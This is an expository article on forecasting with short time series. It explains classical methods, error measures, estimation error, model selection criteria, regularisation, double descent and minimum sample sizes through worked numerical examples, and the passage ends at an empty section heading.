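# Forecasting from short time series: how much history is needed and what can replace it

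## When is a history short?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as monthly sales, hourly electricity demand or yearly rainfall. Time series forecasting uses past measurements to estimate future ones. Forecasters often have little past data. A shop may have sold a product for only eight months, a firm may have published only three annual reports, or a sensor may have gone live last week. With so few data, patterns are harder to detect and models are harder to fit. Thomakos and colleagues (2022) point out in *ShoTS Forecasting* that each data point also matters more, so a single odd month can bias the whole forecast.

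Suppose a company has 36 months of sales figures for one product and must forecast the next 12. The 36 past values are the history, or record, and the 12 months ahead are the horizon. Sales peak every December and dip every February. One full repetition of this yearly pattern is a seasonal cycle, so the history contains three. Each month's figure also contains noise, the part that nothing in the record could have predicted. Most forecasting methods separate pattern from noise using parameters, which are numbers estimated from the data, such as the average level of sales, the growth per month, and the height of December above an ordinary month.

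Whether 36 months of history are enough depends on the forecasting method, and the simplest methods need hardly any data. If the history is too short, what can replace the missing years also depends on the method. Possible substitutes include a prior (a probability distribution over the parameters that the forecaster sets before seeing the series), the records of similar products, known laws of growth, and neural networks already trained on many other series.

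### The classical methods

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon and has no parameters to estimate. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, explains that no method can do better on a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. The naive forecast does badly on seasonal data, because a forecast made in December repeats the Christmas peak in July. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one cycle earlier, so the forecast for next March is last March's sales. It also has no parameters, but it needs a full cycle of history and copies the noise in last March's sales along with the seasonal pattern. The same chapter cites Morlidge's study of several businesses, which found that half of the forecasts in use were no better than the naive one.

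Exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, replaces the last value with a weighted average of all past values. In the simplest version, which MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* sets out, the forecaster keeps a running level and updates it with each new observation:

new level = α × new observation + (1 − α) × old level

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and the forecast is the current level. An observation j steps before the latest one has weight α(1 − α)^j. With α = 0.2, the latest month has a weight of 20%, the month before 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The university lecture slides *Exponential smoothing* describe fuller versions that add a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own smoothing parameter. This family of methods is called ETS, for error, trend and seasonal.

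ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The autoregressive part predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values, and the moving-average part adds a weighted sum of recent forecast errors. "Integrated" means that the model works on the changes from one period to the next, which removes a trend, and then adds the changes back up. Seasonal versions also use values and errors from one cycle earlier. Although some forms of exponential smoothing are special cases of ARIMA, the textbook chapter *ARIMA models* reports that exponential smoothing regularly beat ARIMA in large forecasting competitions on data not used to fit the models. More flexible models are harder to estimate accurately, especially from short records.

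The standard Theta method amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus a constant drift equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the history. The naive, ETS, ARIMA and Theta methods use only the series being forecast and are usually called "classical methods".

### Intervals and errors

A single-number forecast for next December is of limited use without some idea of how far off it may be. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, often 95%. The interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fall inside it.

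With the naive method, if the series is a random walk and one-month-ahead errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, errors h months ahead have a standard deviation of 10 × √h. At 12 months, that is about 35 units, so the 95% interval extends about 68 units either side of the forecast. This calculation treats the 10 as known, but a short record gives only a rough estimate of it. The company also has too little data to estimate the range directly from past sales. With 100 observations, a forecaster can use the fifth-largest as the level that sales should stay below 95% of the time, but the company has only three observations for January.

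To compare methods across products, forecasters need an error measure without units. Percentage errors are the obvious choice, and they break down when sales are zero or close to it. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, instead. It takes two steps:

1. Average the absolute errors of the forecasts on new data.
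2. Divide by the average absolute error that the naive method made on the history. For seasonal data, use the seasonal naive method.

For the company, the divisor is the average size of the 24 year-on-year changes in a 36-month record. A MASE of 0.8 means the forecast errors were on average 20% smaller than those changes.

*Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, uses quarterly Australian beer production from 1992 to 2007 to forecast the next ten quarters. The seasonal naive forecast was off by 13.4 megalitres on average, a MASE of 0.94. Beer production depends heavily on the time of year, so the historical mean and the plain naive forecast did worse, with MASEs of 2.44 and 4.01.

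A MASE above 1 is not always a bad result. For non-seasonal data, the divisor measures errors one step ahead, while the forecasts may reach much further. In the same textbook section, the best of three methods for forecasting the Dow Jones index over 42 trading days had a MASE of 2.79. The divisor also becomes unreliable when the record is short. For monthly data, the seasonal version's divisor is based on year-on-year changes, so thirteen months of data provide only one change, and with twelve months the seasonal MASE is undefined.

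### Why the count of observations misleads

Histories with the same number of observations can support very different forecasts. The beer history's 64 quarterly observations cover sixteen yearly cycles. Sixty-four daily observations cover nine weeks, which is enough to see each weekday nine times but too short to show how the series varies over the year. Sixty-four hourly observations cover less than three days, so they include only two full daily cycles and can't show how a Saturday differs from a Tuesday.

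Likewise, only three of the company's 36 months bear directly on how high December is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, the average of three Decembers has a standard error of 10/√3, or about 5.8 units. That is precise enough if December runs 50 units above the rest of the year, but nearly useless if it runs 5 units above. Halving the standard error would take twelve Decembers. Noisier data need more history, and so do models with more parameters, which is why *Forecasting very short time series*, from the same textbook as the beer example, rejects any fixed minimum number of observations. *Know your time series*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, notes that a forecast 365 days ahead also needs more data than one 30 days ahead.

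Dependence between neighbouring observations reduces the information further. If sales were unusually high in May, they are often still high in June, and the June figure then partly repeats what May already revealed. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, reviews how to measure the loss. Let r be the correlation between one observation and the next, and suppose that the correlation fades geometrically, to r² two steps apart, r³ three steps apart and so on. For estimating the mean of the series, n such observations are then worth about

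n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. With 60 observations and r = 0.8 this comes to 60 × 0.2/1.8, or 6.7. The formula is an approximation for records much longer than the reach of the correlation. Zięba's exact expression gives 7.2, so either way about 7 observations remain out of 60. The standard error of the mean is three times what a forecaster would compute by treating the 60 as independent.

Learning more about the mean takes a longer stretch of time, because measuring more often over the same period adds almost no information. Suppose the 60 observations are daily and the company switches to hourly readings over the same 60 days, which gives it 1,440. Neighbouring hourly readings are much more strongly correlated than neighbouring daily ones, so under the same model of fading correlation the effective number of observations rises only from 6.67 to 6.69.

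This effective number applies to the mean, and other quantities have other effective numbers. Correlation can also improve short-range forecasts. With r = 0.8, knowing today's value as well as the long-run mean reduces the standard deviation of the error in tomorrow's forecast by 40%. This advantage shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. Ten steps ahead, the correlation has fallen to about 0.1, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the mean, which is poorly estimated from the record.

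### When old data mislead

More history is better, or at least harmless, only while the process that generates the data stays the same. Suppose, leaving seasonality aside, that a competitor closed twelve months ago and the company's average sales jumped to a new level. The company can estimate the new level from the last 12 months or from all 36. The 12-month average is right on average but noisy: with noise of 10 units, its expected squared error is 100/12, or 8.3. Noise adds only 100/36, or 2.8, to the expected squared error of the 36-month average, but two-thirds of its data come from before the jump, so on average it falls two-thirds of the way back to the old level.

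| Jump in average sales | Squared error, last 12 months | Squared error, all 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 units | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 10 units | 8.3 | 47.2 |

The old data still improve the forecast after a jump of 2 units, but they make it much worse after a jump of 10. Keeping and discarding them work equally well at a jump of about 3.5 units, roughly a third of the noise in a single month.

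The break-even point drops as recent data accumulate. An example in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) has 250 observations before a shift and 250 after it, so the average of all 500 falls halfway between the old and new means. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a shift of only 9% of the noise's standard deviation would then make the older half harmful. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove more generally, for a class of regression models, that data from before a break are more useful when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when noise was lower before the break than after.

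In practice the forecaster doesn't know when the break happened. *A near optimal test for structural breaks* (Boot and Pick, 2017) shows that this uncertainty favours keeping the old data. Discarding earlier observations improves the forecast only if the break is up to three times as large as it would need to be with a known date, which in the company's case would mean a jump of up to 10 or 11 units. In a large collection of US macroeconomic and financial series, the paper's test found breaks big enough to matter for forecasting two to three times less often than a standard test found breaks. Acting only on those breaks made the forecasts substantially more accurate.

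Gradual change raises the same problem, but with no single date to look for. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared forecasts of monthly inflation from models fitted to windows of different lengths. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months worked best. Most businesses have far less than ten years of monthly data for any product, so too much history is rarely a danger for them.

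*Know your time series* advises against discarding old data, on the grounds that a long record contains more of the market's ups and downs, more Christmases and a fairer picture of the uncertainty, and that exponential smoothing adjusts to change by itself. Exponential smoothing does adjust, but it does so by giving older data less weight, which reduces the amount of data behind the forecast. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, measure this reduction with an effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights on 36 months give an effective sample size of 36, while exponential smoothing with α = 0.2 gives 9, however long the record. Brock and Nagler split the avoidable part of forecast error into a learning error, which shrinks as the effective sample grows and increases with the complexity of the model,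 and a drift error, which comes from relying on data that no longer describe the present. Discounting the past faster lowers drift error but raises learning error. A forecaster who has to discount old data heavily is therefore working with a short history, even if the record goes back decades, and needs a model simple enough to estimate from a small effective sample.

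## Why do models with many parameters fail on few observations?

A forecast can miss for three reasons. Suppose the company fits a model to its 36 months of sales and forecasts next month. Next month's figure will contain noise. The model may also have the wrong form, as when a forecaster projects a flat average for sales that are growing. Finally, the parameters come from 36 noisy figures, so they will be somewhat wrong even if the form is exactly right. This last part is the estimation error. Aue and Burman (2018), in *Estimation of prediction error in time series*, write the expected squared error of a forecast one step ahead as approximately

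σ² + B + C/T

where T is the number of observations, σ² is the variance of the noise, B is the squared error due to the wrong form, and C/T is the estimation error. B stays the same however long the record is. A model with more parameters has a smaller B and a larger C. Suppose that moving from a simple model to a richer one lowers B by 5 and raises C by 200. With 60 observations, the richer model adds 3.3 in estimation error and removes 5, so it forecasts better. With 36 observations it adds 5.6 and forecasts worse, although it is the more accurate description of sales at either length.

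### What each parameter costs

An autoregression of order p, or AR(p), is an ARIMA model with only the autoregressive part, in which each of the last p values has its own coefficient. Akaike (1969), in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, gave the expected squared error of its one-step forecast, for a model with enough coefficients to match the true process, as about σ²(1 + (p + 1)/T). Akaike named this quantity the final prediction error. The extra 1 is the price of estimating the mean of the series. If the forecaster already knows the mean, the error is about

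σ²(1 + p/T)

Each estimated coefficient adds about σ²/T to the expected squared forecast error, whether or not it is useful, where σ² is the noise variance and T is the number of observations. In the AR(1) model, for example, each month's departure from the mean is φ times the previous month's departure, plus noise, and φ equals the correlation between neighbouring months. The least-squares estimate of φ has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/T. The forecast multiplies any error in φ by the latest departure from the mean, which has a variance of σ²/(1 − φ²). The product of these two variances is σ²/T. *Moment bounds and mean squared prediction errors of long-memory time series* (2013) proves that the extra error is also proportional to the number of parameters in models where correlation fades much more slowly.

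Extra coefficients reduce the error on the history because least squares fits them partly to the noise. The average squared error on the history is about σ²(1 − p/T), where σ² is the noise variance. With p = 12 coefficients and T = 36 months, the error is about a third below the noise variance on the history and about a third above it on new data. This is called overfitting, and a forecaster who checks only the fit to the history will overestimate the model's accuracy.

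The p/T formula is a large-sample approximation that underestimates the extra error when p is a sizeable fraction of T. Broersen (2000), in *Finite Sample Criteria for Autoregressive Order Selection*, puts the limit at about one coefficient for every ten observations, which is three coefficients for the company. For a regression on p unrelated, normally distributed predictors, the extra error is exactly σ²p/(T − p − 1). With 36 observations, 12 coefficients therefore add 52% to the noise variance, compared with 33% under the p/T formula, and 24 coefficients add 218%, compared with 67%.

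The formula also assumes a stationary series, one that keeps returning to a fixed mean. Ing (2001), in *A Note on Mean‐squared Prediction Errors of the Least Squares Predictors*, showed that fitting an AR(1) to a random walk adds 2σ²/T to the mean squared prediction error, twice as much as for a stationary series. The naive forecast is an AR(1) with φ fixed at 1, so on a random walk it has the right coefficient and no estimation error. *On prediction errors in regression models with nonstationary regressors* extends this doubling to regressions whose predictor is a random walk.

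### When the true model loses

Estimation error can be large enough that the true model forecasts worse than a false one. Suppose that sales really do follow an AR(1) with a known mean. A forecaster who ignores the correlation and always predicts the mean has an expected squared error of σ²/(1 − φ²). A forecaster who fits φ has one of about σ²(1 + 1/T). Fitting is better only if

T > (1 − φ²)/φ²

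| True φ | Largest possible cut in squared error | Observations needed before fitting φ helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99 |

With 12 observations and φ = 0.2, predicting the mean gives a squared error 4% above the noise variance, while fitting the correct model gives one 8% above it. Strong patterns are worth fitting with only a few observations, although the figure of 3 observations is rough because the formula is unreliable for such a short record. Weak patterns need a long history, and even then fitting them improves the forecast very little.

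The standard error of the fitted φ is about √((1 − φ²)/T), so T passes the threshold in the inequality exactly when φ is larger than its standard error. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* derives the same kind of threshold for other predictors and shows that it still applies when the series shifts just after the history ends, provided that the forecaster knows the predictors' future values. Broersen gives an example of a series with ten true coefficients that shrink steadily in size. With 100 observations, the best forecasting model for that series has only four coefficients.

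In short records, the fitted φ is also too low on average, by about (1 + 3φ)/T when the forecaster estimates the mean too. If sales ran high for most of a short record, the estimated mean is also too high, so the run looks like a smaller and briefer departure than it was. For φ = 0.8 and 36 months, the formula gives an average fitted value of 0.71. Three months ahead, a forecast with that value retains about a third of today's departure from the mean, when it should retain half. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) simulated 10,000 series for each of many values of φ, at lengths from 10 to 50, and concluded that simply adding back (1 + 3φ)/T is too crude a correction for samples this small.

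### A true trend, twelve months ahead

Estimation error grows with the horizon, and a trend shows this most clearly. Suppose sales grow along a straight line plus independent noise, and the forecaster fits a line to T months and extends it h months ahead. *Prediction Intervals*, a university page on regression, splits the error of such a forecast into the error in the fitted line and the noise in the new observation. For a trend over time, the standard deviation of the total error is

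σ √(1 + 1/T + (T + h − m)²/S)

where m = (T + 1)/2 is the midpoint of the record and S = T(T² − 1)/12 is the sum of the squared distances of the months from that midpoint. Under the root, the 1 is the noise, 1/T comes from the uncertain level of the line, and the last term comes from its uncertain slope. An error in the slope matters more the further the forecast lies from the midpoint.

With 12 months of history and a 12-month horizon, the forecast month is 17.5 months from the midpoint of the history and S is 143. Uncertainty about the slope therefore adds 17.5²/143, or 2.14, times the noise variance to the variance of the forecast error. The last column of the table gives the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval when the forecaster knows σ but ignores the estimation error in the fitted line.

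| Months of history | Error 12 months ahead, relative to the noise | Coverage of a "95%" interval that ignores estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.80 | 72% |
| 24 | 1.23 | 89% |
| 36 | 1.12 | 92% |
| 60 | 1.05 | 94% |

The trend in this example is truly linear, so the excess error comes entirely from estimation. In real data, trends bend and noise is correlated from month to month, and both increase the error.

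A flat forecast at the historical average can therefore beat a fitted line even when the true trend is linear. With noise of 10 units and 12 months of data, the flat forecast wins if true growth is below 0.84 units a month, or about 10 units a year. With 36 months, the threshold drops to 0.16 units a month. In both cases the threshold equals the standard error of the slope, the same rule as for φ.

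### Choosing a model from the same short record

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the true φ or the true slope and has to judge from the data whether a parameter is worth including. The fit to the history can't show this, because it improves with every added parameter. Some months could be held back as a test, but a short record has few to spare. Akaike's solution was to correct for how much the error on the history understates the forecast error. The forecaster multiplies the average squared error on the history by (T + p + 1)/(T − p − 1) and picks the order p with the smallest result. For 36 months, the multiplier is 1.12 for an AR(1) and 2.13 for an AR(12), so the AR(12) is chosen over the AR(1) only if it cuts the squared error on the history almost in half.

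Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, extends the idea to any model with a likelihood L, which measures how probable the observed history is under the fitted model. *AIC and Cross Entropy*, an appendix to an online textbook, gives the criterion and its small-sample version for ARIMA models. With K for the number of estimated parameters, including the noise variance, they are

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

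AICc = −2 log L + 2KT/(T − K − 1)

The forecaster chooses the model with the lowest AIC or AICc. Under AIC, an extra parameter has to raise log L by more than 1 to be worth including, however short the record is. Under AICc, the penalty for each extra parameter grows as the number of parameters K approaches the number of observations T.

| Parameters K | AIC penalty | AICc penalty, 100 observations | AICc penalty, 15 observations |
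|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 8 | 16 | 17.6 | 40 |
| 12 | 24 | 27.6 | 180 |

AICc's correction to AIC hardly matters with 100 observations. With 15, AIC's penalty for a model with 12 parameters is 24, and such a model can easily improve its score by more than that by fitting noise. Broersen attributed this failure to how much the fit varies between samples, as well as to its average. At high orders, the logarithm of the error on the history can vary more than twice as much between samples as it does at low orders, so a forecaster who compares many high orders is likely to find one that fits extremely well by luck. In simulations that allowed very high orders, the usual criteria often selected an order close to the maximum. Broersen also found that AICc protects well against this with some ways of estimating an autoregression and poorly with others.

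*Fitting models to short time series*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, reports how many parameters AICc allows on real short series. It uses the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations from the M-competition, a 1982 forecasting contest now often called M1. Hyndman's auto.arima software, which compares ARIMA models by AICc, selected no parameters for 32 series, one for 95, two for 15 and three for 2. Hyndman also co-wrote the textbook that the beer example comes from, and its version of the check, in *Forecasting very short time series*, reports 54, 73, 15 and 2. In both versions, 127 of the 144 series get at most one parameter. These counts don't measure how accurate the selected models were.

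Selecting a model adds error of its own, because the forecaster uses the same noisy record to choose the model and to estimate it. The next table shows the extra squared error for one coefficient in a large sample, where AIC keeps the coefficient if its estimate is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The values are in units of σ²/T, the error added by fitting one parameter.

| True size of the coefficient, in standard errors | Always leave it out | Always fit it | Let AIC decide |
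|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.27 |

AIC guards against the worst mistakes, such as leaving out a coefficient of three standard errors. But when the coefficient is one standard error in size, always fitting it and always dropping it add the same error on average, and using AIC to choose between them adds 20% more. This happens because AIC keeps the coefficient only when noise has exaggerated it. If the true coefficient is zero, AIC keeps it in 16% of histories, and in those the extra error averages 3.6 units, compared with 1 unit if the coefficient were fitted every time. Software that compares dozens of models has many more chances to make this mistake. Averaging the forecasts of several models avoids part of the extra error because the result no longer depends on a single choice.

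### Accepting bias to reduce variance

A forecaster can also keep part of a coefficient rather than all or none of it. If the forecaster halves the fitted coefficient, the extra error is 0.25, 0.50, 1.25 and 2.50 units for true sizes of 0, 1, 2 and 3 standard errors. Halving biases the estimate toward zero but cuts its variance to a quarter. It gives a smaller error than selection by AIC in the first three cases and a larger one in the fourth, where the pattern is strong enough to justify using the full coefficient.

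Methods that trade bias for variance in this way are called regularisation. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error on the history, proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. With a single predictor, this multiplies the least-squares estimate by a number between 0 and 1, and a heavier penalty makes that number smaller. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values instead, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so selects predictors. Early stopping halts a neural network's training before the fit is complete, which leaves the weights closer to their small starting values. In Bayesian terms, all these methods act like a prior that favours small coefficients, and for ridge regression the match with a normal prior is exact.

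Regularisation can also leave a model with many parameters but few effective ones. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, measure the complexity of a ridge regression by its effective degrees of freedom, which count each penalised coefficient as less than one parameter, and as less the more the penalty shrinks it. A model with 1,000 predictors and an enormous penalty has about one effective parameter, its intercept, while a model with 15 predictors and no penalty has 16 and is more likely to overfit a short record.

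It is still difficult to choose the strength of the penalty, which forecasters usually do by testing several values on held-back data. Guo and colleagues did this for monthly stock returns with a 12-month window, training on 11 months and testing on the twelfth. For each month they repeated the procedure 100 times with different random versions of the predictors. The median penalty was typically about 4,600, while the mean was about 470 million, so a few months of data were almost no help in finding the right value. In 48% of months the procedure selected the largest penalty available, which reduces the forecast to the average of the past 12 returns.

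### Do very large models escape?

Some very large models seem to contradict this. In double descent, the error on new data first falls as parameters are added, then rises as the model overfits, and then falls again once the model has more parameters than it needs to reproduce the training data exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to about three decades before the 2019 work that made it famous, and shows it in both a linear model and a neural network.

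Linear regression illustrates the problem with short records. With 36 observations and unrelated predictors, the extra error is 52% of the noise variance for 12 coefficients, 600% for 30, and larger still near 36, where the model has just enough coefficients to fit every point. With more than 36, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the history perfectly. The usual method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which acts like a ridge penalty. For T observations, P coefficients and noise variance σ², the extra error due to noise is then σ²T/(P − T − 1), or 103% of the noise variance for 72 coefficients, 11% for 360 and 0.1% for 36,000.

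The error falls as predictors are added because the model spreads its fit over more of them, and its forecast moves back towards the average. Such a model recovers only a share T/P of any real pattern, where T is the number of observations and P the number of coefficients. With 36 observations, that is 10% for 360 coefficients and 0.1% for 36,000. The model beats the historical average only if the pattern accounts for more of the variation than the noise does. Large models do better when a few dominant combinations of their predictors carry most of the pattern, but a forecaster with one short series can hardly check this.

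*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argued that models with more parameters than observations predict US stock returns better than simple ones. In its most striking case, a model with 12,000 random features, built from 15 predictors, was trained on only 12 months at a time. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) showed that with so many features, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the window that gives more weight to months whose predictors resemble today's. Most of the predictors change slowly, so recent months get the most weight, and the forecast amounts to betting that recent returns will continue.

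The model's bet that recent gains would continue happened to pay off in the historical data. To test whether the model had learned this pattern from the data, Nagel altered the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The model still gave positive weights to recent returns, and its strategy lost money after adjusting for market risk. A method that could learn the pattern from 12 months of data would have reversed its bet.

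In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings, and stress the difference between a model's nominal complexity and its effective complexity. Guo and colleagues later compared the model with 12,000 features with the 12-month average. From 1931 to 2020, the unpenalised model's squared error was about 1% higher than that of the average. Its trading strategy earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.45, against 0.43 for a strategy based on the average and 0.51 for simply holding the market. They also took a version with a tuned penalty and replaced its predictors with ones from randomly chosen other periods. About two-thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one. As the theory predicts, error spiked near 12 parameters and then declined, but only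 to about the level of the simple average.

A second kind of double descent occurs during training, where the error on new data rises and then falls again if training goes on long enough. Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, trained three forecasting networks of that period for up to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 10. The best of the three, FEDformer, improved on about 62% of the benchmarks, by 6% on average. Longer training did not always help. On exchange-rate data, the test error of another network, Autoformer, rose from 0.51 to 1.08 at a horizon of 336 steps. The nine datasets were also long, with roughly 1,000 to 70,000 time steps, and most had several related series. The study gives a reason not to stop training too early on large datasets, but no evidence that a network can be trained from scratch on 36 monthly figures.

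## How much history does a model need?

The number of parameters in a model determines the shortest record from which software can compute them. The model usually needs a much longer record to forecast better than a simpler method, and that length depends on how strong the pattern is and how noisy the data are. The company's 36 months of sales exceed the minimum for computing the parameters of all the classical methods, but the forecasts may still be poor.

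### Counting the bare minimum

A model with as many free parameters as observations can fit every observation exactly. This leaves no error from which to estimate the noise, so the forecaster cannot calculate a margin of error. The model therefore needs at least one more observation than it has parameters. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, worked out this minimum for three common types of seasonal model. According to the summary in *Foresight* (2007), which published the article, seasonal estimates from fewer data would have infinite margins of error.

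The first type is a regression with seasonal dummies, variables that equal 1 in one month of the year and 0 in the others. For monthly data with a trend, it estimates a level, a growth rate, and the differences between eleven of the months and the twelfth. These 13 parameters require at least 14 months of data.

Holt-Winters smoothing is the version of ETS with a trend and a seasonal pattern. The textbook section *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* lists three smoothing parameters for it. The method also needs a starting value for the level, one for the trend and one for each month. The twelve monthly values must sum to zero, so only eleven are free. That makes 16 values to estimate, so the method needs at least 17 months of data.

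A seasonal ARIMA model has few coefficients, but differencing the data uses up observations. In the notation of *Seasonal ARIMA models*, a widely used monthly version is (0,1,1)(0,1,1)₁₂. The zeros mean that it has no autoregressive terms, and the final 1s mean that it has two moving-average coefficients, one for the previous month's error and one for the error a year earlier. The middle 1s mean that it works on differences. Taking the change from the same month a year earlier loses twelve observations, because the first year has nothing to compare with, and taking the month-to-month change of the result loses one more. With 16 months of data, three usable values remain for estimating two coefficients.

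| What the data must supply | Dummy regression with trend | Holt-Winters | Seasonal ARIMA (0,1,1)(0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and trend | 2 | 2 | – |
| Seasonal values | 11 | 11 | – |
| Smoothing or moving-average parameters | – | 3 | 2 |
| Observations lost to differencing | – | – | 13 |
| **Bare minimum, monthly data** | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| **Bare minimum, quarterly data** | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Some sources call for more history. *Optimal Combination Forecasts on Retail Multi-Dimensional Sales Data* (2019) requires a full seasonal cycle of usable values after subtracting those lost to differences and lags. Under this rule, a weekly model with one autoregressive term, one ordinary difference and one seasonal difference needs 54 + 52 = 106 weeks, compared with 55 under the simpler count. The monthly ARIMA model in the table needs 25 months instead of 16. *Know your time series* quotes the 17-month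 minimum for exponential smoothing but advises 24 months for any model of monthly seasonality.

The statistics package SAS runs Holt-Winters on a single seasonal cycle, although its documentation warns of poor results without much more data. Software can use fewer than 17 months of data if it sets the smoothing parameters in advance instead of estimating them.

A forecaster can also lower the minimum by using fewer parameters to model seasonality. Hyndsight suggests Fourier terms, which are pairs of sine and cosine waves. One pair uses two parameters where monthly dummies use eleven, so a regression with a trend would need only 5 observations instead of 14. However, a single smooth wave cannot reproduce a sharp December peak.

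### From computable to useful

Fourteen months are enough to fit the dummy regression, but the fit is almost useless. The table shows the width of a 95% interval for next month's sales, in multiples of the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The widths are calculated assuming that the regression is exactly right and the noise is independent from month to month.

| Months of history | Observations beyond the 13 parameters | 95% interval for next month |
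|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | cannot be computed |
| 14 | 1 | ±22 |
| 18 | 5 | ±3.9 |
| 24 | 11 | ±3.0 |
| 36 | 23 | ±2.5 |
| 60 | 47 | ±2.3 |
| Parameters known exactly | – | ±2.0 |

With 14 months of data, the prediction interval is wide mostly because only one observation is left over after fitting the regression to estimate the noise. The point forecast is also poor. Only January and February have occurred twice, so the regression estimates growth from two year-on-year changes and adds it to last year's figure for the month. If sales are not growing, this forecast has a larger expected squared error than the seasonal naive forecast, and the same is true for every record shorter than 24 months.

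With noise of 10 units, the regression beats the seasonal naive forecast at 14 months only if sales grow by more than 10 units a year, and at 18 months only if they grow by more than about 6. From 24 months on, ten more than the bare minimum, it is more accurate whatever the growth, because it can average at least two observations of each month. These results assume ideal conditions.

de Alba and Mendoza, in *Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, give an example with real data, the average monthly electricity use of homes in Iowa City. In each month of 1978 they forecast the total for the whole year from the data so far. An ARIMA model fitted to the two preceding years, eight months more than the minimum of 16, missed the total by 8.0% on average. Its forecast was 17% too low in April and 19% too high in July, when seven of the twelve months were already known. With seven years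 of history, the average miss was 0.5%, and no forecast was off by more than 1.5%. This is one series and one test year, so the exact figures mean little, but an error of 19% in July is a sign of a badly estimated model.

Short records also make seasonality look stronger than it is. *Know your time series* warns that with too little data, forecasters are much more likely to detect a seasonal pattern that does not exist than to miss a real one. Suppose sales have no seasonal pattern and noise of 10 units. If each calendar month is averaged over two years, the twelve averages will typically differ from the overall mean by about 7 units, which a forecaster could easily mistake for seasonality. If there is a real pattern with typical deviations of 10 units, the two-year averages will typically deviate by about 12. Dan Williams made the same point in the 2007 issue of Foresight, which reports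 evidence that measurements from short series exaggerate the differences between seasons.

### Why "at least 30 observations" is a poor rule

Textbooks and software manuals often give a fixed minimum. SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure* recommends at least 30 observations, since the estimates might otherwise be poor. Another common minimum is 50. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, a guide to evaluating health programmes, traces it to a statement by Box and Jenkins, the statisticians who made ARIMA models popular, and finds no empirical basis for it. The figure is still used. *Time Series Analysis for Physiological and Endocrinological Data*, a 2026 guide, reports that many common methods call for more than 50 samples, but adds that this can be an oversimplification. It counts three parameters in an AR(1) model (a coefficient, a constant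 and the noise variance) and gives a minimum of four samples.

In *Forecasting very short time series*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos reject fixed minimums because the history a model needs depends on both the noise in the data and the number of parameters. They find no justification for the "magic number of 30". Hyndman and Kostenko also consider the published tables of sample sizes too simple, and stress that meeting the bare minimum does not ensure adequate estimates of seasonality.

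By the earlier AR(1) thresholds, 30 observations are far too many if φ is 0.5, where about 3 are enough, and far too few if φ is 0.1, where it takes 99. Seasonal models vary just as much. For a series without a trend, fitting a separate average for each month beats using one overall average only if the record is longer than

0.92 × (σ/s)² years

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s is the typical size of the seasonal deviations, measured as the root of their mean square. With noise of 10 units, the required record runs from one year to fifteen:

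| Typical seasonal deviation | Full years needed before monthly averages help |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 1 |
| 5 units | 4 |
| 2.5 units | 15 |

All three cases have the same model, number of parameters and noise. A rule based on the number of parameters or observations would give them the same minimum.

Rules stated in seasonal cycles are somewhat better because they allow for the difference between monthly and hourly data. Minitab's *Enter your data for Winters' Method* recommends four to five full cycles, or 48 to 60 months for monthly data. SAS requires three years for its standard X-12-ARIMA procedure, which separates the seasonal pattern from the rest of a series. These figures suit a moderately strong pattern that stays the same from year to year. If the pattern changes, the model also has to estimate how. De Alba and Mendoza report that the econometrician Philip Hans Franses thinks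 such models need three decades or more of monthly or quarterly data.

### When flexible models catch up

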